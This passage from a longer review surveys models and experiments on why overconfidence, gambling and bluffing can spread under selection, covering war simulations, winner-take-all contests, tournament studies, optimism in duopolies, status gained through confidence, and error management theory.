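A low threshold has the opposite effect. If states are willing to attack neighbors they believe are twice as strong as themselves, a state with α = 0.5 attacks only when it is actually stronger. Johnson and colleagues report that underconfident states do best when w is below 0.5. The change presumably comes some way below 0.5, because overconfidence is still clearly ahead at that value.

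The researchers find it ironic that reluctance to attack helps overconfident states take over. They also think thresholds above 0.5 are more realistic than lower ones, since states seldom attack without a significant advantage in power.

Risk-taking can succeed in the simulation just as overconfidence does. A state with α = 2 and a threshold of 0.5 attacks any neighbor less than twice as strong as itself. An unbiased state that knows the odds and still attacks the same neighbors has the same chance of survival.

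### What if wars were expensive?

In the main simulations, fighting destroys nothing. The loser gives one province to the winner, and both keep all the resources they fought with. An average state that loses a war is left with 17 of its 18 provinces and an undamaged army, unless the lost province contained its capital. A state can therefore survive many failed attacks while it waits for a run of luck.

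Johnson and colleagues also tested what happens when fighting uses up resources. In these simulations, each side loses resources equal to a fixed share, q, of what its opponent commits to the war. The median confidence of the surviving states fell as q rose. Overconfident states still did best when q was fairly low, but not when it was high.

This way of calculating losses especially hurts overconfident states, because a state loses more when it attacks a stronger opponent than when it attacks a weaker one. If q is 10%, the state with 180 units that attacks a neighbor with 240 loses 24 units, or 13% of what it has. Its neighbor loses 18 units, or 7.5%, so the attacker becomes relatively weaker even before either side has won.

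Overconfidence succeeded on grids of many sizes and with different numbers of states, but war destroyed no resources in any of the 162 combinations, so these results are little evidence that overconfidence succeeds when war is destructive.

Johnson and colleagues reply that a higher attack threshold would let overconfidence survive higher costs, as would more valuable prizes, such as unoccupied land that neither side has to lose. The point about prizes agrees with Johnson and Fowler's finding that the bias depends on the ratio of prize to cost. Johnson and colleagues add that leaders often enjoy the gains from war without suffering its costs, so high costs might not select against overconfidence at all.

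That last argument does not fit their own simulation, which has no leaders, only states that survive or disappear. A president who stays away from the front can still ruin the country, and the country's habits may disappear with it. The argument would work better in a model where leaders compete for office, because a leader could then be rewarded for a war that weakened the state.

The paper suggests that overconfidence may have benefited states when conquest was more profitable, but that modern wars are more expensive because of nationalist insurgencies, low tolerance for casualties and intervention by bodies such as NATO. It does not claim that overconfidence still benefits states.

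### Alliances and learning

States in the simulation cannot defend one another. Johnson and colleagues accept that defensive alliances would protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence. They argue it is still informative that joint attacks arise without planning while joint defense does not, since a defensive alliance requires members to make commitments and to stop one another from leaving the fighting to others.

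That is a real difference, but the rules exaggerate it. A state may attack a neighbor for land, and two states that attack the same neighbor at once help each other. No rule allows a state to send resources to a neighbor under attack, even if the sender would be the next victim, so joint defense could not have emerged however useful it was.

The states also cannot learn. Johnson and colleagues say that learning would only speed up the result, because states would copy their most successful neighbors, which are overconfident. This is plausible if states learn by imitating winners. But a state that learned from its own defeats would become less confident each time it lost to a neighbor it had expected to beat, and overconfident states have more such defeats.

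### When only the best score counts

Most runs of the war simulation end with one state owning the whole grid, so how overconfident states do on average matters little compared with whether one of them does better than every other state. The same is true of any winner-take-all contest.

Van Veelen and Nowak illustrate this with roulette. People who believe they are good at roulette lose money on average, but the biggest winners are people who play often. If only the biggest winners survive or find imitators, the belief will spread.

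This does not require a false belief. Suppose six people compete for a single prize for the highest score. One plays safe and always scores 10. The other five gamble, and each scores either 15 or 0 with equal chance. The gamblers average 7.5, so the safe player does better on average.

The safe player wins only if all five gamblers score 0, which happens in 1 of 32 contests on average, or about 3%. The gamblers share the other 97%, so each wins about 19% of contests. If the organizers instead paid everyone in proportion to their scores, the safe player would earn a third more than the average gambler.

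A single gambler among five safe players does even better. She scores 15 half the time and wins whenever she does, while each safe player wins 10% of the time. Gambling can therefore spread even when it starts out very rare.

To see how fast gambling spreads, suppose that a large population divides at random into groups of six in every generation. The winner in each group has six offspring, who play as their parent did, and the losers have none. If 1% of the population gamble at first, their share rises to 3% in the next generation and then to 9%, 23%, 52%, 84%, 97% and 99%. Over these seven generations, the average score falls from almost 10 to about 7.5.

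Whether this is bad depends on whose scores matter. The best score in a group of six gamblers is nearly always 15, compared with 10 in a group of safe players. One excellent result may be worth five failures if the contestants are laboratories looking for a vaccine, but the failures matter more if they are banks holding people's savings.

### When selection favors the gamble

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, worked out how general this result is. They found that when groups are small, winner-take-all contests such as patent races often don't eliminate people who avoid risk, contrary to what economists had long suspected.

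In the main model, an infinite population divides at random into groups of m players. Each player inherits one gamble from a fixed list, which may include a safe option with a guaranteed score. The highest scorer in each group leaves m offspring with the same gamble.

A gamble is called "favored" if the players who choose it win more than their share of contests, whatever the mixture of players in the group. If k of the m players choose it, the probability that one of them wins must be greater than k/m, for every k from 1 to m − 1. A favored gamble always takes over, because its share of the next generation equals its share of the wins, which is larger than its present share as long as anyone still chooses something else.

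Selection does not always favor the riskier gamble. In one of their examples, a safe player always scores 1, while a gambler scores 2.5 with a probability of one third and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1, but the safe player wins two out of three contests between them, so safe play takes over.

The result changes as the groups get larger:

| Players in each contest | Equal share of wins | One gambler among safe players wins | One safe player among gamblers wins | What takes over |
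|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 67% | Safety |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 44% | Safety |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 30% | A mixture of both |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 19.8% | Gambling |

The gambler has a one-in-three chance of beating any number of safe players, because the result depends only on whether her own gamble succeeds. A safe player wins only if every gambler fails, so each additional gambler lowers the safe player's chance.

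In small groups, there may be no best choice. Dekel and Scotchmer add a third option, which scores 1.5 with a probability of two thirds and 0 otherwise. In contests between two players, the options then form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The third option usually beats the safe one, the safe one usually beats the riskier gamble, and the riskier gamble beats the third option five times out of nine. The three can balance if safe players make up one seventh of the population and the other two types three sevenths each, but Dekel and Scotchmer did not check whether a small disturbance would upset this balance.

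In large groups, only the highest possible scores matter. Dekel and Scotchmer say that one gamble "tail dominates" another if, above some score, it always gives at least as good a chance of exceeding any given mark, and at some point a better one. They prove that if one gamble on the list tail dominates all the others, it takes over whenever the groups are large enough. (The proof assumes that its scores fill an unbroken range, but also works with minor changes if there are finitely many possible scores.)

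Such a gamble can have a far lower average score than the safe choice. Suppose a player can take a guaranteed score of 10 or a 1% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 0.11, but it tail dominates the safe choice because 11 is more than 10. The gamble takes over if each contest has at least 645 players. The safe choice takes over if there are 100 or fewer.

The number of competitors matters as much as how the prize is structured. Selection favors a gamble with a small chance of success only when there are hundreds of competitors. In a contest between two, a gamble can displace a safe option only if it beats that option more than half the time.

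### One contest for everybody

Dekel and Scotchmer found that the effect becomes weaker when the whole population competes for a single prize. In their second model, one winner is the parent of the entire next generation, and offspring occasionally switch to another gamble by mutation.

Suppose some players have an equal chance of scoring 1 or 2, and others have an equal chance of scoring 0 or 2. The first option is better, but in a large population somebody always scores 2, so chance decides among those who do. Never scoring 0 therefore gives the first type almost no advantage, and the population spends about half its time as each type. If the same players met in many small groups, some groups would have no one who scored 2, and the better option would slowly take over.

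A gamble reliably wins the single large contest if it can produce a higher score than the alternative ever can, the population is large enough that some gambler almost always succeeds, and mutations are rare. For example, a gamble that scores either 15 or 0 meets the first condition when the alternative is a guaranteed 10.

Neither model applies when contestants spend most of the prize on winning it. Dekel and Scotchmer describe Wärneryd's model of rent-seeking, in which people spend money competing for a benefit such as a government license. Many attitudes to risk can survive in this model because the spending uses up the winnings. In the unusual cases where only one survives, it is the one closest to indifference to risk.

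### Gambling for partners

Selection can favor gambling even if there are several winners. In 1996 the economist Arthur Robson published a model of a society in which men can have several wives. In his summary in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), each woman chooses a man based on the share of his wealth that she would receive. Gambling is worthwhile because men compete for wives through their relative wealth. Dekel and Scotchmer add that the men in this model choose very risky gambles if they gamble at all.

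A simplified example shows why. Suppose a woman will marry a man only if her share of his wealth is at least 10 cows. A man with 15 cows can have one wife, and his other five cows do not help him find a second. If he bets those five on a coin toss, he ends up with either 10 cows or 20. He keeps his one wife if he loses and can have two if he wins, so the bet raises his expected number of wives without changing his expected number of cows. A man with five cows has even less to lose, because he cannot marry without gambling.

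If nobody can have more than one wife, only the second man still has a reason to gamble. Rubin and Paul made a similar argument earlier, that young, poor men take risks because they have little to lose and much to gain by crossing a threshold of wealth.

It is uncertain whether humans inherited a taste for gambling in this way. Dekel and Scotchmer note that fewer than one in ten male elephant seals ever breeds, and they cite evidence that men take more risks than women, but they call their evidence "at best indirect". Robson notes that such simple models seem to exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

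### Gambles that fail together

All these results are weaker if the gamblers share the same luck. Suppose the five gamblers in the first example all bet on the same coin toss, so they all score 15 or all score 0. The safe player now wins half the time instead of 3% of the time, and each gambler wins only 10% of the time. Rival companies could share luck in this way if they all bet on the same unproven technology.

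Whether gamblers share the same luck affects their survival even without a winner-take-all prize. Suppose each gambler has either three offspring or none, with equal chance, while each cautious rival always has 1.2. If each gambler's luck is independent, the gamblers average 1.5 offspring and spread faster, but if they all share the same luck, the first bad generation wipes them out.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, derive the general rule for gambles in numbers of offspring. Selection makes individuals judge independent risks only by the average number of offspring, but makes them more averse to risks that everyone shares. Robson and Robalino also describe experiments by Oprea and Robalino in which people treated the two kinds of risk differently, even though the shared risks were shared only with others in the laboratory.

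### What people do in tournaments

Laboratory tournaments test whether people gamble more when only the winner is paid. Nobody dies or goes bankrupt in these experiments, so they cannot show whether cautious people would eventually disappear.

In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2019) let participants pay to raise their average performance, to make it more variable, or both. Under a winner-take-all prize, participants spent substantial amounts on variability, as theory predicts. A scheme with three prize levels gave the experimenters some control over both kinds of spending, but participants were slow to change their habits. Dividing the prize can therefore discourage gambling, though perhaps not quickly.

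People also gamble in tournaments when it does not help them. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017), in *No Guts, No Glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of the participants followed it in the first rounds, and most of those who took risks increased them as the game went on.

Participants took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when the experimenters stopped telling them after each round what the winner had done. The second result suggests that people were copying winners who had been lucky. Bold strategies can spread this way even where they are not worth the risk, because the many people who took the same risk and lost attract less attention.

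More frequent feedback can also change the effect of competition. In an earlier experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) had people invest in a risky lottery over nine rounds. People usually invest less when they check their returns often, perhaps because they notice more losses. In a tournament, frequent checking led them to invest more. Compared with ordinary payment, tournament incentives increased risk-taking among people who checked often and reduced it among those who checked rarely.

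In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied contests in which two players each chose between a safe and a risky strategy. They showed that the choice should depend on how large a lead one player has and on whether the risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together, and their participants mostly behaved as predicted. For example, an investor who is ahead can protect her lead by buying the same risky shares as her rival, since both will then gain or lose the same amount. If they must pick different shares, buying a risky one no longer guarantees that she stays ahead.

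Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) summarise earlier tournament studies and reach a similar conclusion in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They report that people often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes more of the prize. The size of the effect depends on the rules, whether they are ahead and what happened in earlier contests.

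Overconfidence can even make people gamble less. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) analyzes contests in which players choose how much risk to take and how hard to work. A player who thinks he is much better than his rival chooses a low-risk strategy to limit the role of luck, just as a tennis player who is sure he is better would rather play five sets than one because a longer match leaves less to luck. A player who thinks he is only slightly better chooses a high-risk strategy, because reducing the role of luck would make both players work harder.

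## How visible confidence makes rivals yield and followers choose it

In Johnson and Fowler's model, contestants cannot tell how confident their rivals are, though people in real contests often can. A boxer watches his opponent walk to the ring, and voters hear how certain a candidate sounds. Visible confidence can help a contestant because a rival may back down without a fight or a group may choose its most confident member as leader.

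### Bluffing and self-deception

Wrangham (1999), in *Is military incompetence adaptive?*, asked why armies fight battles that both sides expect to win, since at least one side must be wrong. He divided military engagements into raids, in which only one side can assess the other beforehand, and battles, in which both can. Raiders seem to judge their chances accurately and suffer few losses. The misjudgments occur in battles, even though both sides can assess the enemy.

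Wrangham did not think a few bad generals or the limits of human reasoning could explain this. He proposed two ways an inflated belief could help an army win. The first is that the belief suppresses doubt and fear, which make people fight worse. Suppose two wrestlers are equally strong, but one believes he has an 80% chance of winning, and this steadies him enough to raise his real chance from 50% to 55%. He is still badly overconfident, but he will beat his more realistic opponent more often than not.

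An army that looks certain of victory may frighten its enemy into retreating. The biologist Robert Trivers long argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A man who believes his own exaggeration isn't hiding a lie, so he is less likely to hesitate or stammer.

People who deceive themselves are less able to back down than people who bluff deliberately. A poker player who knows his hand is weak can fold when the bluff fails, but a commander who has convinced himself of his strength will stay and fight. If the enemy commander has done the same, neither will yield. Wrangham concludes that self-deception helps the individual but makes violence more intense.

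A bluff can also work without the bluffer believing it. Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel (2022), in *The Cocksure Conundrum*, describe male fig wasps, which threaten each other with their mandibles. Some males grow mandibles 50% larger than their body size would predict. These males fight less and mate more often than ordinary ones, but when they have to fight, they do badly and suffer more injuries.

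Johnson, Wrangham and Rosen (2002), in *Is military incompetence adaptive? An empirical test*, tested Wrangham's two explanations for inflated beliefs. If these beliefs improve performance, they should appear in every kind of fighting. If they serve to bluff the enemy, they should appear in battles but not in surprise attacks, because a hidden attacker has no one to bluff. The data, from the US Historical Evaluation Research Organisation, covered mainly the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars. The results favored the bluffing explanation.

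Johnson, Wrangham and Rosen accept that other explanations are possible. For example, an army planning a surprise attack chooses the time, place and target, so it can avoid any enemy that looks too strong. Its judgments would then be more accurate than those made before a battle, even if no army ever bluffed.

### Optimism as a commitment

Confidence, unlike a bluff, can make a rival yield even when the rival knows it is unfounded. Heifetz and Spiegel (2000), in *On the Evolutionary Emergence of Optimism*, showed that "cautiously" optimistic people can take over a population in this way. Their optimism makes them act more aggressively than realists, and others adjust their behavior in response.

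Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If one firm makes 4 units, the other earns (8 − q)q by making q units, so it earns the most by also making 4. Two unbiased firms therefore make 4 units each, sell them at a price of 4 and earn 16 each.

Suppose one firm believes that the 12 is 15, and its rival knows this. The rival thinks the belief is wrong, but it expects the optimist to produce a lot and lower the price, so it cuts its own output. The optimist makes half of 15 minus the rival's output, and the rival makes half of 12 minus the optimist's output. Both conditions hold only when the optimist makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The price falls to 3, and the optimist earns 18 while its rival earns 9. If both firms are visibly optimistic, they each make 5 units and earn 10.

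| Payoff to the firm on the left | Against an unbiased firm | Against a visible optimist |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased** | 16 | 9 |
| **Visibly optimistic** | 18 | 10 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, with optimism as defection.

The firm in this example overrates the market rather than itself, so its error is optimism bias. The argument also applies to overconfidence, because a firm that overrated the appeal of its own product by the same amount would produce the same extra output.

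Too much optimism is harmful even when rivals can see it. Against an unbiased rival, a firm that overestimates the 12 by t earns 16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9. This is highest at t = 3, the bias in the example. At t = 6 the firm earns 16, the same as with no bias, and beyond that it earns less.

In Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, the authors work out where such a population ends up. If the true size of the market is α and b measures how strongly one firm's output lowers the other's price, the bias that takes over is

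b²α/(4 + 2b − b²).

When b = 0, the firms sell in separate markets and selection favors realism. In the example, α is 12 and b is 1, so the bias is 12/5, or 2.4. The proof covers values of b below 1, but the calculation gives the same answer for identical products (b = 1). Each firm believes α is 14.4, makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, while realists would earn 16. Customers benefit because the price falls from 4 to 2.4.

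Heifetz and colleagues prove that this population can resist newcomers. They also prove that the population always ends up at this one bias if every level of bias is present at the start and firms that earn more become more common.

### Why a small bias is nearly free

Optimism costs a firm some profit by leading it to produce more than is best for it. For a small bias this cost is tiny, because profit changes very little near the best output. If the rival does not react, a bias of 3 costs the firm 2.25, but a bias of 0.3 costs only about 0.02. The benefit from the rival's reaction shrinks much more slowly as the bias gets smaller, so a visible bias of 0.3 still raises the firm's profit by 0.38.

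In a companion paper, *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel use this reasoning to show that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's view of its payoffs, some amount of distortion helps the player. The result supports optimism no more than altruism or spite, and it does not establish whether optimism or pessimism helps.

Whether optimism is an advantage depends on how one side's actions affect the other and how the other responds. In the two-firm example, each firm's output hurts its rival, and the rival responds by cutting back. Optimism is also an advantage if each side's effort helps the other and encourages it to work harder. If b is −0.5 in the formula, as it might be for partners in a joint project, the population settles on a bias of about 1.1. Both partners are then better off, with a payoff of 66.6 each, compared with 64 for a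 pair of realists.

Optimism backfires if a rival responds to aggression with more aggression. Suppose two states are deciding how many weapons to build, and a state with x weapons whose rival has y gets

6x + xy − x² − 10y.

A rival's weapons harm a state but also make the state's own weapons more useful, so each state responds to a build-up with one of its own. Two unbiased states build 6 weapons each and get −24 each. If one state visibly believes that the 6 in the formula is only 3, it builds 4 weapons and its rival builds 5, which raises the biased state's payoff to −22. If both believe this, they build 3 each and get −12 each, whereas an unbiased state facing such a rival would get −15. Selection therefore favors states that underrate their own weapons.

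The two-firm example is thus a poor guide to contests in which rivals match each other's moves. Whether visible boldness helps depends on whether the other side is likely to give way or escalate, and that may differ between companies deciding how much to produce and armies deciding how much to arm.

### Beliefs that rivals cannot see

The optimistic firm gains only because its rival reacts to its belief. If the rival cannot see that belief and produces the usual 4 units, the optimist produces 5.5 and the price is 2.5. The optimist then earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned as a realist.

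Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, made this objection in general form by studying players who cannot observe each other's preferences. A bias then cannot influence a rival's choice, so it only makes its owner choose badly. Players who pursue their true payoffs are evolutionarily stable in this case.

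Heifetz and colleagues agree that the advantage disappears if beliefs are never visible, but they find that it survives if beliefs are visible some of the time. Let u be the share of encounters in which the firms cannot see each other's beliefs. In the example, the bias that takes over is

24(1 − u)/(10 − u).

The bias falls from 2.4 to about 1.3 if beliefs are hidden half of the time, and to below 0.3 if they are hidden 90% of the time. An earlier version, *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (Heifetz and Spiegel, 2001), also found that biased people can take over even if they sometimes play against nature, which does not react to their beliefs.

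A rival may not need to see the optimist's belief if it can learn from the optimist's behavior. Suppose each firm responds to what the other produced last time. In the first period the optimist makes 5.5 units and the rival makes 4. In the second the rival cuts its output to 3.25, half the difference between 12 and 5.5, and the optimist earns 17.9. Over time the outputs approach 6 and 3, the same levels as if the rival had known the optimist's belief from the beginning.

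This defense requires the rival to learn while the optimist does not. The optimist repeatedly expects a price of 6 and gets 3. A firm that checked its sales figures would soon correct its belief and lose the advantage. Heifetz and colleagues suggest that this explains why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence. That may be true of people's opinions of themselves, which are hard to check, but a firm that misjudges its market by a quarter will learn of the error from its accountants.

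A realist might also pretend to be an optimist. To model this, Heifetz and colleagues let each firm display a bias different from its real one, at a cost of c times the square of the difference. The displayed bias then ends up (1 + 4c)/4c times as large as the real one. If c is 1, firms display 1.25 times their real optimism, and if c is 0.1, they display 3.5 times as much. The real bias also shrinks as c falls. Trivers's theory therefore depends on lying being difficult, because where people can lie easily, selection favors bluffers who know the truth over people who have fooled themselves.

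Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya raise a further problem for optimism when players can see each other's preferences. They let players have any preferences, and find that a population can then be stable only if it reaches an efficient outcome. Two optimistic firms are far from efficient, since they earn 11.52 each and could earn 18 each if each made only 3 units. Newcomers could act like optimists when they met optimists, but make 3 units each when they met each other. They would earn as much against optimists as optimists do, and more against their own kind. Optimism wins in the two-firm model partly because the firms can differ only in how large they think the market is.

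Researchers still debate how much rivals must be able to see. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare glimpse of a rival's true preferences can upset an otherwise stable population. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, replies that this happens only if the glimpse fully reveals those preferences. If the signal carries almost no information about the rival, how often players receive it makes no difference, as long as each player in the original population strictly preferred its own choice to any other.

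### When overconfidence and bluffing evolve together

Li and colleagues combined bluffing with the payoffs of Johnson and Fowler's model. Each player has a real ability that never changes, an overconfidence level and a bluffing level, all between 0 and 1. A player believes its ability is its real ability plus its overconfidence, while others see its real ability plus its bluffing. It claims the prize if it believes its ability is greater than the ability its rival displays.

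Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize. Ann has an ability of 0.5 and bluffs by 0.4, while Bob has an ability of 0.7 and neither bluffs nor overrates himself. Ann's ability looks like 0.9 to Bob, so he walks away. If Ann is realistic about her own ability, she walks away too, because 0.5 is less than Bob's 0.7, and her bluff gains her nothing. If she overrates herself by 0.3, she thinks her ability is 0.8, so she claims the prize and gets it without a fight.

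If Bob also overrates himself by 0.3, he thinks his ability is 1.0 and is no longer afraid of Ann. They fight, and she loses. Bluffing therefore makes overconfidence more useful to the bluffer, and overconfidence also protects people against others' bluffs.

The players occupy a network of 10,000 to 100,000 positions and compete only with their neighbors. In the simplest network, a square grid that wraps around at the edges, everyone has four neighbors. After playing against all of them, a player compares its total payoff with that of one random neighbor. The probability that it copies the neighbor is 88% if the neighbor earned 0.2 more and 12% if the neighbor earned 0.2 less. The player copies overconfidence and bluffing separately, so it may pick up one without the other.

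Losing a fight can interrupt this process. With probability p, the fight exposes the loser, whose overconfidence and bluffing both drop to the lowest levels in the population. Li and colleagues call this drop punishment. Another parameter, δ, makes everyone see rivals as weaker than they appear. A higher δ leads to more fights and so more chances of exposure.

Without punishment, the modest bluffers disappear first. Once only strong bluffers remain, the more overconfident among them take over. This order fits the example of Ann and Bob. A population of bluffers who judged themselves realistically would leave many prizes unclaimed for an overconfident player to pick up.

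When fights always expose the loser and δ is 1, punishment hits almost half of the population early on. The population never settles on one type, and players with low levels of both traits coexist with others who bluff heavily but are only moderately overconfident. Bluffing is also the more common trait in every other setting Li and colleagues tested. They explain that bluffing helps a player immediately by driving rivals away, whereas overconfidence leads a player into fights.

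Raising the probability of exposure reduces both traits only slightly, while raising δ reduces them a lot. A player who bluffs successfully never has to fight, so it avoids the penalty for losing even when that penalty is certain. In real contests too, making people prove their claims more often may work better than treating exposed boasters more harshly.

When players have more neighbors in the network, they bluff more but are slightly less overconfident. When p and δ are both 1 and each player has four neighbors, bluffing falls to its minimum as the prize becomes more valuable. This does not happen with eight or sixteen neighbors. Players also bluff more in networks where a few of them have very many neighbors, and these networks limit overconfidence when fights are common.

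Bluffing helps players of low ability most, but they also take most of the punishment because they lose the fights. Players with an ability above 0.5 rarely lose, so they risk little by being exposed and end up more overconfident and bluff more than average.

Some of these results follow from the rules. Overconfidence cannot fall below zero, so underconfidence could not appear here, although it wins in Johnson and Fowler's model when prizes are small compared with the cost of fighting. This limit may partly explain why the benefit-cost ratio has so little effect on overconfidence. The players also believe every display, even when the whole population is exaggerating. In reality, people who live among boasters learn to discount what they hear, which makes bluffing less effective.

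### Confidence and social status

A group choosing whom to listen to faces a similar problem, even though it does not have to fight anyone. It can see people's confidence more easily than their ability. According to Ronay and colleagues, justified and unjustified confidence produce the same behavior, such as strong opinions and a relaxed manner, and observers largely fail to tell the two kinds apart.

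Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, tested in six studies whether people gain status by overrating themselves. In one study, about 240 business students in project teams marked the entries they recognized on a list of historical names, events and books. Some entries, such as "Bonnie Prince Lorenzo", were made up. Students who claimed to recognize more of the made-up entries had higher status in their teams at the end of the semester.

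That study could not show whether confidence led to popularity, because students who were already popular might have become more confident. Another study therefore changed people's confidence experimentally, and those whose confidence went up gained status in their groups. A fourth study looked at how overconfident people gained status and found that they behaved in ways that made them appear competent, such as speaking more often and in a more confident tone.

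The researchers also asked whether people overrate themselves because they want status. Mayiwar and colleagues (2026) repeated the study that measured this, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as successful in its entry on *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the original measure of the desire for status were about 0.19 standard deviations more overconfident. On an alternative measure, the difference was 0.31. These associations are modest, and the replication did not test whether overconfident people obtain the status they want, which matters more for selection.

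Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, tested whether groups take that status away once they learn the truth. In three studies, group members found out how well everyone had really done and still thought well of those who had overrated themselves. If people outside the laboratory are equally forgiving, the model by Li and colleagues overstates how far exposure holds overconfidence back.

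Tenney and colleagues (2019) found a limit to this tolerance in *Is overconfidence a social liability?* Once observers learned how people had really performed, they viewed those who had stated their confidence in words more negatively than cautious people. Those who had shown confidence only through their manner kept their advantage over cautious people. Someone who only looks confident has made no definite claim and can later deny having made one.

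The experiments in *Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) give the most direct support to Trivers. After 688 participants had worked on a difficult mental task, half learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Participants then privately rated their own performance, and those who expected to persuade someone overrated themselves more than those who did not.

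The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback, so some became more confident by luck. These people were more persuasive in the conversations that followed, so confidence helped to convince others even when it had nothing to do with ability. The experiments do not show that self-deception evolved to help people persuade others. Someone preparing to argue his own case will naturally think about his strengths, and may become more confident in them as a side effect.

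### Choosing overconfident leaders

Being chosen to lead a team is a bigger reward than gaining status within it. In *The emergence of male leadership in competitive environments*, Reuben and colleagues (2012) had groups choose a leader to compete against other groups' leaders at a task everyone had done before. The groups chose women much less often than the women's past results justified. The researchers found that the main cause was men's inflated memory of their own results, rather than men lying to the group about those results or responding more strongly to the money at stake.

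Groups may do little to stop boasters from becoming leaders because they may never notice the small loss in ability that results. Suppose two candidates each have an ability between 1 and 10, with every whole number equally likely. One reports it honestly, the other adds 2, and the group picks the higher figure or tosses a coin if they are equal. The boaster gets the job 68% of the time, compared with 50% if both were honest. Yet the average ability of the chosen leader falls only from 7.15 to 6.98, because the boast changes the decision only when the two candidates are close in ability.

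If both candidates add 2, the boasts cancel out and the group again picks the better one. But a candidate who stays honest while others exaggerate is at a disadvantage, so exaggeration can spread even in a group that would prefer the most able leader.

The larger danger comes after an overconfident leader gets the job. Ronay and colleagues write that companies select for overconfidence when they appoint chief executives, even though overconfident leaders are more likely to make investments that destroy value and to commit fraud in financial reports. For the claim about selection, they cite Goel and Thakor (2008), which presents a theoretical model rather than data on appointments. In that model, managers compete for promotion, and the overconfident ones take more risk because they underestimate it. The best results therefore tend to come from them, as in the winner-take-all contests, so the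 company promotes them even though its board is trying to choose well.

Ronay and colleagues argue that this problem has become worse over time. In a small community, people remember who boasted and failed. A modern executive can move to another company before the results of his decisions are known, and his new colleagues have only his word and manner to judge him by. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about the distant past, and large organizations have records, auditors and references that small communities lack.

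## Whether selection favours false beliefs or only bold behaviour

In most of the models so far, an actor's payoff depends on its behaviour rather than its beliefs. A manager who took the same risks as his overconfident colleagues, but judged the odds accurately, would be promoted just as often. The models may therefore explain why bold actors spread without explaining why people overrate themselves.

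### When weak odds are worth acting on

Error management theory is the best-known attempt to explain biased beliefs by evolution. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced it in 2000, in work on how men and women misread each other. A man who wrongly thought a woman was interested in him was rejected, while one who wrongly thought she was not missed a chance to have children. If the second mistake did more harm to his reproduction, selection would favor men who tended to make the first. By the same logic, women should underestimate men's willingness to commit, because overestimating it could leave them alone with a child, which was the worse outcome for them. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extended the argument to many other biases, including positive illusions.

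Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. Let b be the net gain from success and c the loss from failure, and let doing nothing bring 0. The expected payoff of trying is

pb − (1 − p)c,

which is above zero whenever

p > c/(b + c).

If success brings a gain of 4 and failure a loss of 1, trying is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of success is above 20%. An attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, although it will probably fail. Someone who makes 100 such attempts can expect 70 failures and a net gain of 50.

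McKay and Efferson (2010) show in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that a moderate difference between the gain b and the loss c is enough to change behavior a great deal. The threshold is 50% when the gain equals the loss and 20% when the gain is four times as large. Making the gain 99 times as large lowers it only another 19 points, to 1%.

An actor who knows p, b and c can follow this rule exactly. To make the same choices, an actor who attempts only what it thinks will probably succeed must overestimate its odds of success by a factor of b/c, which is four in this example. It then sees a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) as 50% (odds of 1 to 1). It sees a 30% chance as 63% and goes ahead, and sees a 10% chance as 31% and holds back, just as the accurate actor does.

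The same rule favours fear when missing a danger is the worse mistake. If jumping away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy and failing to jump away from a snake does harm equal to 50 units, jumping is the better choice whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. Haselton and Nettle therefore expect people to be too hopeful about what they can achieve by their own efforts and too fearful of dangers from outside. They cite a finding that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers.

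Error management thus gives no general reason to underrate harm. Where a danger is severe and precautions are cheap, it favors exaggerating the danger.

### Bold actors with accurate beliefs

Acting on a 20% chance may be worthwhile even if mistaking it for a 50% chance is not. In 2013, Marshall and colleagues argued in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict did not make the crucial distinction between biases in belief and biases in the resulting behavior. A distorted belief can lead to the best action if another part of the decision process is distorted in the opposite direction.

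In Johnson and Fowler's model, an actor claims the prize if θ₁ + k > θ₂ + ν. Neither the prize r nor the cost c appears in this rule, so an unbiased actor makes the same choice whether the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of a fight or a hundredth of it. Selection can adjust only the actor's bias, k, to suit the stakes. On this view, overconfidence spreads in the model because it compensates for a decision rule that ignores costs and benefits.

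Moving k to the other side of the inequality gives

θ₁ > θ₂ + ν − k.

An actor could judge its own strength correctly and still claim the prize unless its rival looks stronger by k or more. It would make the same claims as the overconfident actor in every encounter, so in the bear example it would earn exactly what the overconfident newcomer earned.

Van Veelen and Nowak, commenting on the model, wrote that the winning strategy could be "wired into the brain" in two ways. People might fight only when they think they are stronger, but overestimate their strength. Or they might be fully rational and see themselves accurately, but fight rivals who seem slightly stronger because the prize justifies the risk. They left the question of which description fits people better to future research.

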